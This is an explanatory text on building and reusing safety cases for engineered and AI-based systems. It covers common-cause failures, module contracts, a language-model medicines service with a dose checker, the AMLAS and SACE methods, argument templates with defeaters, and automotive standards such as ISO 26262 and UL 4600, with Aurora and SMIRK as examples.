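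Five per cent is not a pessimistic choice. *Typical Common Cause?*, an unsigned blog post about industrial shutdown systems, puts the usual assumption at 2–5% and notes that field data in a 2015 report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gave surprisingly high estimates. A blog post is weak evidence for what is usual, but ignoring dependent failures is well known to make risk estimates too low. Zio (2025) teaches engineers that it leads to "gross underestimation of risk" in redundant systems. Zio's examples of shared causes include extreme environmental conditions, hardware that both systems use, and human error, as in the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant.

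Software makes β harder to guess. Two copies of the same program, given the same input, will usually make the same mistake, so β can be close to 1. Two different programs may still be prone to fail on the same inputs. Suppose that 1% of demands are unusually difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures on the difficult demands are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of demands, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million given by multiplying the two channels' failure rates, even though the channels share no component.

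### What the contract has to record

Kelly anticipated that an analysis in one module may treat two parts as independent without saying so, while a model of the system in another module shows that they are connected. He therefore required engineers to check the modules' evidence and context for consistency before joining them. SCSC adds a check that the supporting claims are strong enough for the claim above them. In its example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week and another can support it only from Monday to Friday, so the contract is invalid no matter how good the weekday evidence is.

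For the reactor, matching "channel A fails once in 1,000 demands" and "channel B fails once in 1,000 demands" to the system's claim is not enough. The contract should also record:

- how often both channels may fail on the same demand, as a claim with its own evidence
- the value of β, or another measure of dependence, and the reason for believing it
- everything the channels have in common, including sensors, power, software, maintenance staff and suppliers
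- the range of demands for which the figures hold, and whether both channels find the same ones difficult
- the versions of both channels, and the changes that would require a new check.

With β at 5%, a contract that accounts for shared causes supports a claimed failure probability of about five in 100,000. If the system needs one in a million, the engineers have to change the design or find much better evidence of independence. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the total would still be about two in a million.

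The list is harder to fill in than to write. Different teams describe the context of their modules in different terms, and Fenn and colleagues found that these contexts would hardly ever match directly. They settled for a weaker test, which requires that the supporting claim hold throughout the context of the claim it supports and that all the contexts be consistent with each other. They left how to assess this to further work. Fourteen years later, SCSC still calls it "extremely difficult" to decide which context matters in a complex system. For instance, someone might overlook that the test computer's processor ran at a different speed from the product's.

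Commercial secrecy also makes dependencies between modules harder to find. The current standard lets a module have several interfaces, partly so that a supplier can hide its intellectual property, as ACWG explains. But two suppliers could each hide that they buy the same pressure sensor from the same factory. An engineer comparing their interfaces would see no connection, even though each interface was accurate. The contract has to require suppliers to disclose shared parts, even if only to an independent assessor.

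### An application on a model that its supplier updates

Suppose a company answers patients' questions about medicines using a language model that a supplier hosts and updates. The model drafts each answer, and a separate program checks the doses before the patient sees it. The model gives a dangerous dose in one draft per 1,000, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those, so a dangerous dose reaches a patient once in a million answers. The company covers the model and the checker in separate modules of its safety case and joins the modules with a contract.

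Several changes could then leave the claims about each part intact and still alter the risk to patients:

| Change | Model's error rate | Checker | Combined claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs faster but writes the same drafts | Unchanged | Works as before | Still true |
| The model starts giving doses in grams | Unchanged | Works as specified, but only for milligrams | False |
| The model makes half as many errors, but subtler ones | Better | Still catches the old kinds of error | False |
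| The checker's maker rebuilds it on the same model | Unchanged | Passes its old tests | Unknown |

The third change is the least obvious. Suppose the supplier's updated model gives a dangerous dose once in 2,000 drafts, half as often as before, but the checker misses one in ten of the errors that remain. A dangerous dose then reaches a patient once in 20,000 answers, fifty times as often as before the update.

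A good contract would catch the change of units by recording that the checker needs milligrams. It would also forbid anyone to rebuild the checker on the same model without a new analysis. Subtler errors are harder to deal with, because the contract can state that the checker's figure applies only to the kinds of error in its tests, but no one can list in advance the kinds that a future model will make. The IAWG worked out each component's dependencies from its software design, and Fenn and colleagues stress that the argument is valid only if that list is complete. A language model has no comparable design document that predicts its answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that traditional safety cases rely on "well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures, and known failure modes", and describes generative AI as the opposite.

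The supplier may also know nothing about this service. Makers of car parts face a similar problem when they certify a component before they know which vehicle will use it, but they can state the conditions the component needs. The supplier of a general-purpose model may never have promised anyone that doses will appear in milligrams.

The company could use a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and treat every update as a replacement module. SCSC recommends a separate index of which versions belong together, so that a new version of one module doesn't force a revision of every document that cites it. The index would show that the old evidence concerned an old model, but the company would still have to produce new evidence. If 3,000 representative drafts contain no dangerous dose, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Testing the one-in-a-million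 claim directly would take about three million answers without a failure. To test the checker alone on 3,000 dangerous drafts, the company would need about six million drafts from the updated model if one in 2,000 were dangerous. Engineers could write dangerous drafts themselves, though these might not resemble the model's own mistakes.

The company could also redesign the service to depend less on the model. Rushby notes that engineers can sometimes show that a component behaves safely without assuming anything about another, even if it works better when the other behaves well. Ordinary software could insert every dose from a pharmacist's table and block any answer that contained another number. Updating the model could then not change the doses, so the argument about doses would still hold. But the service would refuse some useful answers, and the model could still tell a patient to stop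 taking a medicine they need.

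## Patterns for robots and machine-learning components

Most machine-learning components, like the language model in the medicines service, have no design document that predicts their behaviour. In the control-system example, engineers could prove that hazard H1 cannot occur because they had a written specification of what the design must do. But nobody can fully specify how a pedestrian looks to a camera, so engineers collect examples and let an algorithm find a rule that fits them.

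Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe training as a search for a function. The training data are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* might be an image and *y* its correct label. They assume that some unknown function *f* produced the labels, and the algorithm looks for a function *h* that approximates it. Because nobody has *f*, a reviewer can't check *h* against it as they would check ordinary software against its specification, so the review depends on how well *h* does on examples. One high-definition video frame contains over six million values, so any set of examples covers very little of what a camera might see.

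Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a component to do and the requirements they manage to write down. Developers often save work by using the data in place of written requirements. This works poorly for rare events, such as a child running in front of a fast car, because the data may contain hardly any examples. Failed tests are also less useful than in ordinary software, because a trained model has no faulty line of code for a programmer to find. Adding the failed image to the training data may correct the model's output only for that image.

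McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers need to supplement them where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The University of York has published two supplements, AMLAS for a learned component and SACE for the whole machine.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages. In each, engineers produce certain documents and use them to fill in a GSN pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an automatic braking system, counts 34 items of evidence in all.

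| Stage | Main claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | The arguments from the later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The model meets those requirements, in a measurable form that preserves their intent | Expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | The data for training and testing are sufficient | A justification of the data requirements, and checks that the data meet them |
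| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a sufficient way | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs its developers have not seen | Independent tests, formal verification or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Checks of the hardware, integration tests and plans for monitoring |

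Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for an invented component that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's video.

**Scoping.** The detector has three safety requirements. It must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These figures make sense only when considered with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate just under 1% could mean nearly 18 false detections a minute, so the car must detect the same sign in several frames before it brakes.

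A detector could also meet the 95% figure by always seeing 19 signs and never seeing the twentieth. It would pass if each sign appeared in the same number of frames and the engineers measured the rate over all frames together, but the car would run the twentieth sign every time. Like the two reactor channels, successive frames of the same muddy sign do not fail independently. The AMLAS pattern includes an explicit assumption that the system's engineers chose the right requirements, and the safety case for the whole car has to support that assumption.

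The engineers now turn the three requirements into something they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The model must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and objects in front of the sign.

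To justify the threshold, Paterson and colleagues propose showing that a box inaccurate enough to fail the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But the safety argument needs the converse, that any detector that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also fails the score. Since the score is an average, a few badly misplaced signs might barely change it. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures for safety requirements as an open question.

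**Data.** AMLAS requires engineers to consider four properties of the data:

- *Relevance.* The car will drive in the United Kingdom, but the images come from Germany, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs.
- *Completeness.* The six features have three or four settings each, which gives 1,728 combinations. The team needs examples of every one that could really occur. It has too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
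- *Accuracy.* Each box must contain the whole stop sign, even if something partly hides it.
- *Balance.* The team wants equal numbers of each road sign. It has too few of some wildlife warnings, so it merges them into a single class.

Part of the evidence for accuracy is that the people drawing the boxes had learned to label partly hidden *vehicles*, but the requirement concerns stop signs. This is probably a slip in an illustrative example, but it shows how someone can fill in every part of a pattern and still cite evidence about the wrong thing. The merged class is also questionable, because it makes the numbers equal by changing what the team counts.

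Unbalanced training data can have serious effects. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Because 93.6% of its training data came from men, its results for women could be much worse than the published ones.

**Learning.** The team picks a type of model that has worked in similar settings, trains many versions and tests them on data kept back from training. If several versions pass, the team has to weigh missed signs against false detections. It records its reasons in a log. Much of the evidence from this stage is about how people worked, as with the integrity-level claims in the control-system example.

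**Verification.** A separate group tests the chosen model on data it has hidden from the developers and looks for realistic conditions that make the model fail, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The group may also use formal verification, which in the stop-sign example could prove that no fog below a certain density changes the model's answer on any image in the test set. This result is much weaker than the proof about H1 because it covers only different amounts of fog on those images. The engineers would also need to show that real fog stays below that density.

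Researchers have formally verified that a neural network version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, gives no inconsistent alerts within certain regions of its inputs. But ACAS Xu takes in only a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and the proofs do not yet scale to many of the large networks that industry uses. For images, the proofs often cover only tiny changes to the pixels. Hawkins and colleagues point out that someone can know a network tolerates a pixel change of 0.06 and still know little about how it performs in rain.

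When the model is deployed, the team repeats the tests on the real hardware, because the car's computer may need a compressed model that stores its numbers less precisely. Engineers then monitor the model in use and have to provide a fallback if it stops meeting its requirements. They also check whether the requirements are still right. For example, hospitals already use a prostate cancer tool whose engineers found, after deployment, a hazard they had not identified during design. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the engineers had to return to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

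AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with generative AI such as large language models. Another group extended it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for patients with sepsis and learned by trial and error rather than from labels. The group found the first two stages hard because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what would make a treatment unsafe. They had to identify the safety requirements themselves, since a pattern could show only that such requirements were needed.

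### SACE and the robot's surroundings

A robot can identify every object correctly and still hurt someone by making a bad decision. SACE, short for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, therefore covers the whole machine and the place where it works. York first issued it in 2022. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out eight stages in the current version:

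1. Define what the machine does by itself, and where and in what situations it does it.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios.
3. Write a "safe operating concept", which states how the machine must behave to deal with those scenarios.
4. Divide these requirements among the machine's parts, level by level.
5. Justify the design at each level.
6. Find and manage the dangerous failures that the design could introduce.
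7. Show that the machine stays safe if it leaves the conditions it was designed for.
8. Verify that the machine meets its requirements.

One of the running examples in SACE is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. In the first stage, the engineers describe the building. They have to record what the walls and doors are made of, because lidar, which senses objects with laser light, may not detect a glass door. But every extra detail multiplies the combinations they must analyse, and SACE has no formula for when to stop adding detail.

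In the second stage, the engineers look at each decision the robot makes. When an object may be in its path, the robot can carry on, slow down, go round or stop. The object may or may not be there, and the robot may or may not believe it is there, so there are 16 combinations. If the object is there and the robot doesn't know, the robot will probably hit it. If the robot stops, it may block the corridor. A false belief can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the car behind could hit it.

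The engineers write each hazardous scenario as an activity, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, the office robot is following its planned path, an object is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. They leave out the robot's beliefs, since a false belief is only one possible cause. SACE treats interactions much more fully than the functional breakdown pattern, which covered all the interactions between the dough mixer's functions in a single box. Much of the work of finding hazards in SACE is studying interactions, though mainly those between the machine and its surroundings.

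The top claim in the pattern for this stage is very ambitious. It states that the engineers have identified *all* the hazardous scenarios. The evidence is the analysis and a report on its validation, which might involve an independent reviewer or simulations. Yet Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open place such as a city street. The claim may be reasonable for a fenced-off factory, but the evidence can't establish it as written for a street.

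The third stage can include restrictions for when something goes wrong. For example, a driverless shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may still take its passengers to a safe place at low speed. In the seventh stage, the engineers must show that the machine can recognise the limits of its permitted conditions, and they must have a plan for minimising risk outside them.

SACE assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", which is far from settled for self-driving cars. When the UK Law Commission asked the public whether such a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority. SACE also doesn't cover safety management after deployment or any extra risks from several autonomous machines working together, so a separate SACE safety case for each of fifty cooperating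 warehouse robots would not be enough.

Other researchers have reused SACE mainly as a process. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts it for trains that are still at the concept stage, when engineers want to know whether a design is feasible before spending much on it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to generate unusual scenarios, which could help with SACE's second, seventh and eighth stages. Railway engineers still have to identify the hazards of their own trains, and generated scenarios are useful only if they could happen where the machine will operate.

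### Templates that include reasons for doubt

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at Adelard, wrote templates for autonomous systems on behalf of Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. They describe a range of templates, from a legal template for a will, where someone else has done all the thinking and the user fills in the details, to a Microsoft Word template, which takes care of the routine parts and leaves the user to think. They wanted something closer to the Word template, because the technology is new and users need to develop their own understanding of it.

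Bloomfield and colleagues' templates use Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and limit each step of an argument to one of five types: dividing a claim up, replacing it with an equivalent one, making it more precise, calculating or proving a value, or supporting it with evidence. A "side claim" justifies each step. If an engineer replaced "the sensor is reliable" with "the sensor meets its requirements", the side claim would be that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Stating this separately lets a reviewer challenge the semantic gap between the two claims. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their outlines to save space, but they say that a real safety case would need them.

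Besides one for safety requirements, the set contains templates for four subjects:

- **Hazard analysis.** The author argues that the criteria, the process and the people were suitable, and that the analysis found all the relevant scenarios and all the potential controls.
- **Safety monitors.** Separate guards watch the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and the system has recovery actions for when something is wrong.
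- **Learned components.** The example is a sensor. Confidence in it comes partly from real and simulated trials, and partly from how the team developed and checked it.
- **Change over time.** The author argues that the agreed changes are adequate, that the team makes and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for doing so is adequate.

The office robot's three guards might keep it away from stairs, detect a dirty camera and limit its speed. The monitor template includes a side claim to justify how the guards work together. That claim could be hard to support, because a guard that relies on the same camera as the object detector may fail when the detector does.

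Bloomfield and colleagues also supply generic templates for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think its support is inadequate. For example, a trial in which the office robot missed a tenth of obstacles would rebut the claim that it detects 99% of them. Learning that every test took place in one building would undercut the claim, even if the robot had passed them all.

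The generic pattern starts with a claim and the confidence that the evidence seems to justify. The safety case's author then lists sources of doubt. Those that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest include hazards the case may have omitted, personal bias that may have affected it, and tests that may have covered too little. The author assesses how much these doubts matter and restates the claim with a revised level of confidence. A side claim must justify the method of revision.

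There is no generally accepted method for calculating confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as a research topic. They expect that in many cases engineers will deal with the doubts until they judge them insignificant, then call the result "adequate". The pattern makes people write down their doubts, but it doesn't provide a way to determine when they have done enough. It also relies on someone thinking of the doubts, so Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with officials and outside experts to help identify them.

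*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a more detailed record of each doubt, including the part of the system it affects and the conditions in which it arises. Reviewers can then see if nobody has recorded a doubt about a robot's brakes, or about wet floors, and ask why.

### Published cases for robots and uncrewed aircraft

Engineers have applied these methods to several real machines, but the published cases are often demonstrations of a method rather than approved safety cases for machines in service.

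Denney and Pai's 2015 report on patterns and the AdvoCATE software includes part of a safety case for the Swift, an uncrewed aircraft. A partial case can show how such software handles an argument, but not whether a complete case would satisfy a regulator. One of the six patterns the report introduces deals with turning an informal requirement into a formal one that software can check. It includes optional claims that the formal versions of the requirement and the system are faithful to the originals. An engineer might reasonably omit these claims for a simple numerical limit, but they could be the hardest part of the argument for a camera that has to recognise a runway.

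In later work, which Paterson and colleagues summarise, Denney and Pai proposed a general framework for checking safety while a system is running. They demonstrated it on uncrewed aircraft that taxi with the help of neural networks. The framework is reusable, but they had to work out what to measure and how the aircraft should recover if the measurements showed a problem, and those details are specific to the task.

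*ACCESS* (2024) describes an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. The reusable parts are RoboChart, an existing language for modelling robots, and a general method for building a system around its assurance case. The case also needed safety requirements, arguments and a model of the safety controller specific to this vehicle. Formal verification of the model provides some of the evidence. The vehicle is a case study for the method, so it does not show how well the argument would apply in service. The case for BlueROV2, the other underwater vehicle, reused argument patterns more directly.

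Paterson and colleagues' fullest example of using AMLAS is a wildfire alert system. Its safety case uses all six stages and addresses two main hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. The stages and patterns came from AMLAS, but the hazards and the evidence that the engineers had controlled them were specific to the system. Paterson and colleagues report clinical use of the prostate cancer tool, but it advises doctors and is not a robot.

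None of these is an accepted reference case for a robot, and none covers a collaborative arm that works beside people, a mobile delivery robot or a care robot. The SACE office robot example is the closest to a typical product, but it is a series of illustrations with no test results. Even a complete case for that robot would be only partly reusable. A manufacturer using the same motors and brakes could probably keep much of the argument about them. But if its customer's building had glass doors or visiting children, the manufacturer would have to redo the first two stages and then check which later claims still held.

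## Safety case templates for road vehicles

A carmaker sells one model to thousands of people who will use it on different roads, so it cannot survey every road in advance the way the maker of an office robot can survey a building. It also buys many of the parts from other companies. Four standards now shape safety cases for vehicles with automated functions. ISO, the international standards body, publishes three of them, and Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, developed the fourth.

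| Standard | Source of harm | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical or electronic parts malfunction | The safety requirements are complete, and evidence from development shows that the system meets them |
| ISO 21448 | The system works as designed, but the design can't cope with a situation or with foreseeable misuse | The risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptably low |
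| ISO/PAS 8800 | An AI component gives wrong or unsuitable outputs | The component meets safety requirements derived from the vehicle's |
| UL 4600 | Anything that could make an autonomous vehicle dangerous | The whole vehicle is acceptably safe, and its maker has considered every relevant topic |

A car can meet ISO 26262 and still be dangerous, because the standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions. If a working camera can't pick out a pedestrian at dusk, the problem falls under ISO 21448. Some AI components don't need all the standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that estimates a battery's remaining charge, because the component has no complex sensors.

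The development process in ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) starts with a safety argument and a set of safety requirements for the AI component, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). A carmaker might accept one fatal crash per billion kilometres, but the people training its pedestrian detector need a different figure, such as the share of pedestrians the detector may miss. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already converted the first figure into the second. Engineers generally have not done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over.

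### ISO 26262 and its unwritten argument

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause. They grade each one by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. The three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. The engineers then write a safety goal for each event and turn it into requirements for the vehicle's systems, then for the electronics, and then for individual hardware and software components.

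Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, observe that every compliant system shares the same basic argument, although the standard never sets it out. They see little value in just writing down this common structure. The main task is to explain why, for a particular car, meeting the requirements at one level satisfies those at the level above.

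Birch and colleagues use the example of an electric car that could accelerate by itself while moving slowly among pedestrians, a hazard they grade as level B. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. They say companies don't usually document why meeting such a goal makes a car safe. In this example, they reason that the driver can still stop before hitting anyone if the excess stays below the limit.

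Once someone has written the reason down, an assessor can test it. An excess acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared for one second adds 1.5 metres per second to the car's speed and carries it an extra 0.75 metres. But the goal permits a stronger surge if it ends within a second. An excess of 4 metres per second squared for 0.9 seconds would add 3.6 metres per second to the car's speed and carry it about 1.6 metres further. The stated reason doesn't cover that surge, so the engineers would need a tighter goal or evidence that drivers can cope.

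### Turning clauses into claims

In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues at McMaster University and a Toyota research centre built a template directly from the standard's clauses. Their running example is adaptive cruise control. A carmaker would complete the template before building any product in the range, so that everyone knew in advance what evidence to collect and how good it had to be.

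Most of the clauses describe steps in a process. A rule called "Flip-It" turns each step into a claim and reverses the order, so that later steps rest on earlier ones:

- The engineers have verified the functional safety concept, which is the plan for detecting and handling faults.
  - They have verified the safety goals.
    - They have a safety plan.
      - They have defined the product.

The rule applies to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements. It is easy to follow, but it treats a prerequisite as support. Engineers must define a product before they can verify its safety goals, but defining the product and having a plan don't show that the goals are right. A car with a badly chosen limit on acceleration could still have a complete chain like this.

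The "Conjunctive" rule produces better arguments. It applies when a claim depends on several others. For example, to support the claim that a hazardous event has the correct integrity level, the template requires separate claims that the engineers correctly estimated the event's severity, exposure and controllability. These three grades determine the level, so together the claims establish it.

Chowdhury and colleagues also add claims about completeness, which the control-system argument lacked. Whoever writes the safety case has to argue that the search for hazards was thorough, that its results suggest further hazards are unlikely, and that the searchers had the right expertise. This rule covers only about 1% of the requirements, but Chowdhury and colleagues consider its effect large.

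### UL 4600's prompts

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement and a list of "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address. The standard doesn't provide a ready-made argument to fill in. It grades the prompt elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A safety case may omit topics that don't apply to the vehicle. The scope statement published by ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

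A manufacturer may claim that its vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough. Under the version of UL 4600 that went to a vote, the manufacturer had to support this claim with at least two figures, the rate of missed objects and the rate of "ghost" objects that aren't there. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that manufacturers could choose their own tests and add other measures. They also had to work out for themselves why the resulting rates were good enough.

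*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports another prompt, which highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. The total can reveal a problem that an argument organised hazard by hazard might hide. If a truck had 200 independent hazards and each caused a serious crash once in 100 million hours, each might look negligible on its own. Together they would cause a serious crash every 500,000 hours, so a fleet of 1,000 trucks in constant use would have one about every three weeks.

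UL 4600 doesn't specify how many such crashes are acceptable. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of risk as defined in the safety case, so the manufacturer has to choose that level and defend it. A manufacturer could address every prompt and still set a poor target. Nat Beuse, who helped develop the standard while he was head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". Its prompts remind an author of topics other people have thought of, and a template built from ISO 26262 also supplies the claims, but neither provides the reasons that apply to a particular vehicle.

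### The operational design domain

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the ODD for the company's self-driving trucks, which first carried freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston. The trucks have a top speed of 75 miles an hour. At launch, the limits for driverless operation included sustained winds of 25 miles an hour and gusts of 35.

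In a GSN diagram, the ODD is a context statement beside the top claim, so it limits every claim below. A company can remove a hazard from the argument by narrowing the ODD. For example, Aurora's software is not designed for ice, so the company doesn't send out trucks when roads are icy. But the argument then needs new claims that the dispatcher will know about the ice before a truck leaves, and that the truck will detect any change in conditions on the way and reach a safe place to stop. Aurora's trucks can slow down, pull over and contact a remote specialist for help.

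The ODD also limits which scenarios engineers have to consider under ISO 21448. They sort these into four groups, for which Aurora gives examples:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A broken-down vehicle on the shoulder | An icy road |
| **Unknown** | A helicopter landing on the highway | An oversized load, such as windmill blades, if no engineer had ever considered one |

Engineers use brainstorming, road tests and simulation to find unknown dangers, then change the vehicle or restrict its use. They can never list the unknown dangers that remain, so they have to estimate how often the vehicle will encounter one. If a fleet drove a million representative miles without meeting a new danger, its owner could be about 95% confident that the rate was below three per million miles. That figure would apply only to similar roads and weather. Opening a route to Phoenix would extend the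 ODD, and the miles driven between Dallas and Houston would provide little evidence about dust storms.

### Safety elements out of context

Suppliers often develop a part before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262 permits this by treating the part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes safety requirements and surroundings for the part, develops it to suit them, and gives the carmaker both the evidence and the assumptions. The carmaker must then show that each assumption is true of its car. If one is false, somebody has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference doesn't matter. The list of assumptions works much like a contract between modules, except that the supplier has to write it before knowing what the other module will be.

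Suppose a supplier makes an accelerator pedal with two position sensors, similar to the one in Birch and colleagues' electric car. The supplier assumes that integrity level B is enough, that the car's controller will compare the two signals, and that the car can tolerate a wrong signal for half a second. One carmaker connects only one sensor to save on wiring. Another puts the pedal in a car so powerful that it could hit someone within half a second. The supplier's evidence about the pedal is still true, but neither car is safe. Only the carmakers could discover this, by checking the supplier's assumptions.

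The supplier of a pedal has to make fairly few assumptions, but the supplier of a learned pedestrian detector would have to assume where the camera sits, how the windscreen affects the image, what pedestrians wear and what the weather is like. These assumptions are in effect an operational design domain (ODD), and a carmaker may find it difficult to tell whether the assumed ODD matches the real one.

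### Aurora's framework

Aurora has published the top four levels of the framework from which it derives its safety cases. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Three of the five claims below it are that the vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works, when something fails, and when someone misuses it or an unavoidable event occurs. The other two are that the company resolves the safety problems it identifies and that the company is trustworthy.

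Engineers tailor this framework to each type of vehicle and operation. Aurora (2022) estimated about 200 claims for testing with a human operator on board, almost 500 without one, and about 550 for driverless vehicles that customers own and run. Removing the operator eliminates the claims about hiring and training operators but adds many more, such as a claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe stop after a fault.

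*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains how Aurora, by then Beuse's employer, used the standards. UL 4600 doesn't cover road tests of prototypes with human operators, so Aurora had to write those claims itself. It also words claims loosely so they will last. One claim is that the company reviews prevailing standards and documents its adherence to them. The claim names no particular standard, so Aurora can replace an outdated one without rewriting the argument. But a loose claim is easier to satisfy, so the choice of standards needs as much scrutiny as the claim.

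As one piece of evidence, Aurora recreated in simulation fatal crashes involving human-driven trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. It concluded that its system would have avoided all 29 in which it could have been driving the truck that started the crash. This is encouraging evidence that the system avoids fatal human mistakes, but it can't show how often the system would make mistakes that a human driver wouldn't, because crashes caused by human drivers don't include such mistakes.

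A board of Aurora's senior leaders and executives approves or rejects each safety case, whereas Britain's offshore operators need a regulator to accept theirs. Beuse and Lieu argued against making safety cases compulsory in the United States, saying this could turn them into a box-ticking exercise. Aurora has an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but Haddon-Cave's complaints about military safety cases suggest that the risk is real. A proposed law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of autonomous commercial trucks to make a safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the safety case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system.

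Outside firms have begun voluntary reviews of companies' safety cases. Edge Case, a safety firm, announced that a three-month audit had found Aurora's safety case well structured and actively maintained. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its processes for creating claims, finding evidence and managing its safety case. Such audits can identify a neglected or disorganised safety case, but a well-run process can still produce a false claim. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) proposes that assessors also compare a company's argument with a reference case that other experts have reviewed, and evaluate the evidence separately.

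Progress reports can be misleading too. In September 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, had completed 93% of its safety case for long-haul operation. That figure may help investors follow the project, but it doesn't measure how close the truck is to being safe, because the remaining 7% could include the claim that the truck can detect pedestrians at night.

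### SMIRK, a complete case in a simulator

The companies keep most of their evidence private, but a Swedish research team published the whole safety case for the learned component in SMIRK, a system that detects pedestrians and brakes for them in a simulator. The team released both the software and the safety case under an open-source licence. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the team says it believes this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS, York's six-stage method for learned components, by people who hadn't developed it.

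The team produced every item of evidence that AMLAS calls for. It tested the detector's accuracy on still images and also whether SMIRK could detect a pedestrian and brake in time, because many dangerous failures appear only when the whole system is running. A separate check looks for images unlike those in the training data, on which the detector may be unreliable. The safety case was large even though the ODD was deliberately minimal, so a system for ordinary city streets would presumably need a far larger one.

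The team learned three main lessons from developing SMIRK. The most important for safety is probably that objects other than pedestrians are particularly hard to represent in simulated training data. A simulator contains only what somebody has put in it, so it may lack the shop dummies, posters of people and coats on railings found on real streets. A low rate of false alarms in the simulator is therefore weak evidence about a real street, where braking for a poster could cause the car behind to crash.

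The team also found that measuring a detector's performance is unintuitive enough for developers to need training in it. The third lesson was that everyone on a project has to agree on which kind of error is worse, and any formula that picks the best version of the model contains that judgement. For example, the formula might have to rank a version that misses 2% of pedestrians and brakes for nothing every 1,000 kilometres against one that misses 4% but brakes for nothing only every 10,000 kilometres. AMLAS can prompt people to record the judgement, but the right balance depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the traffic around it.

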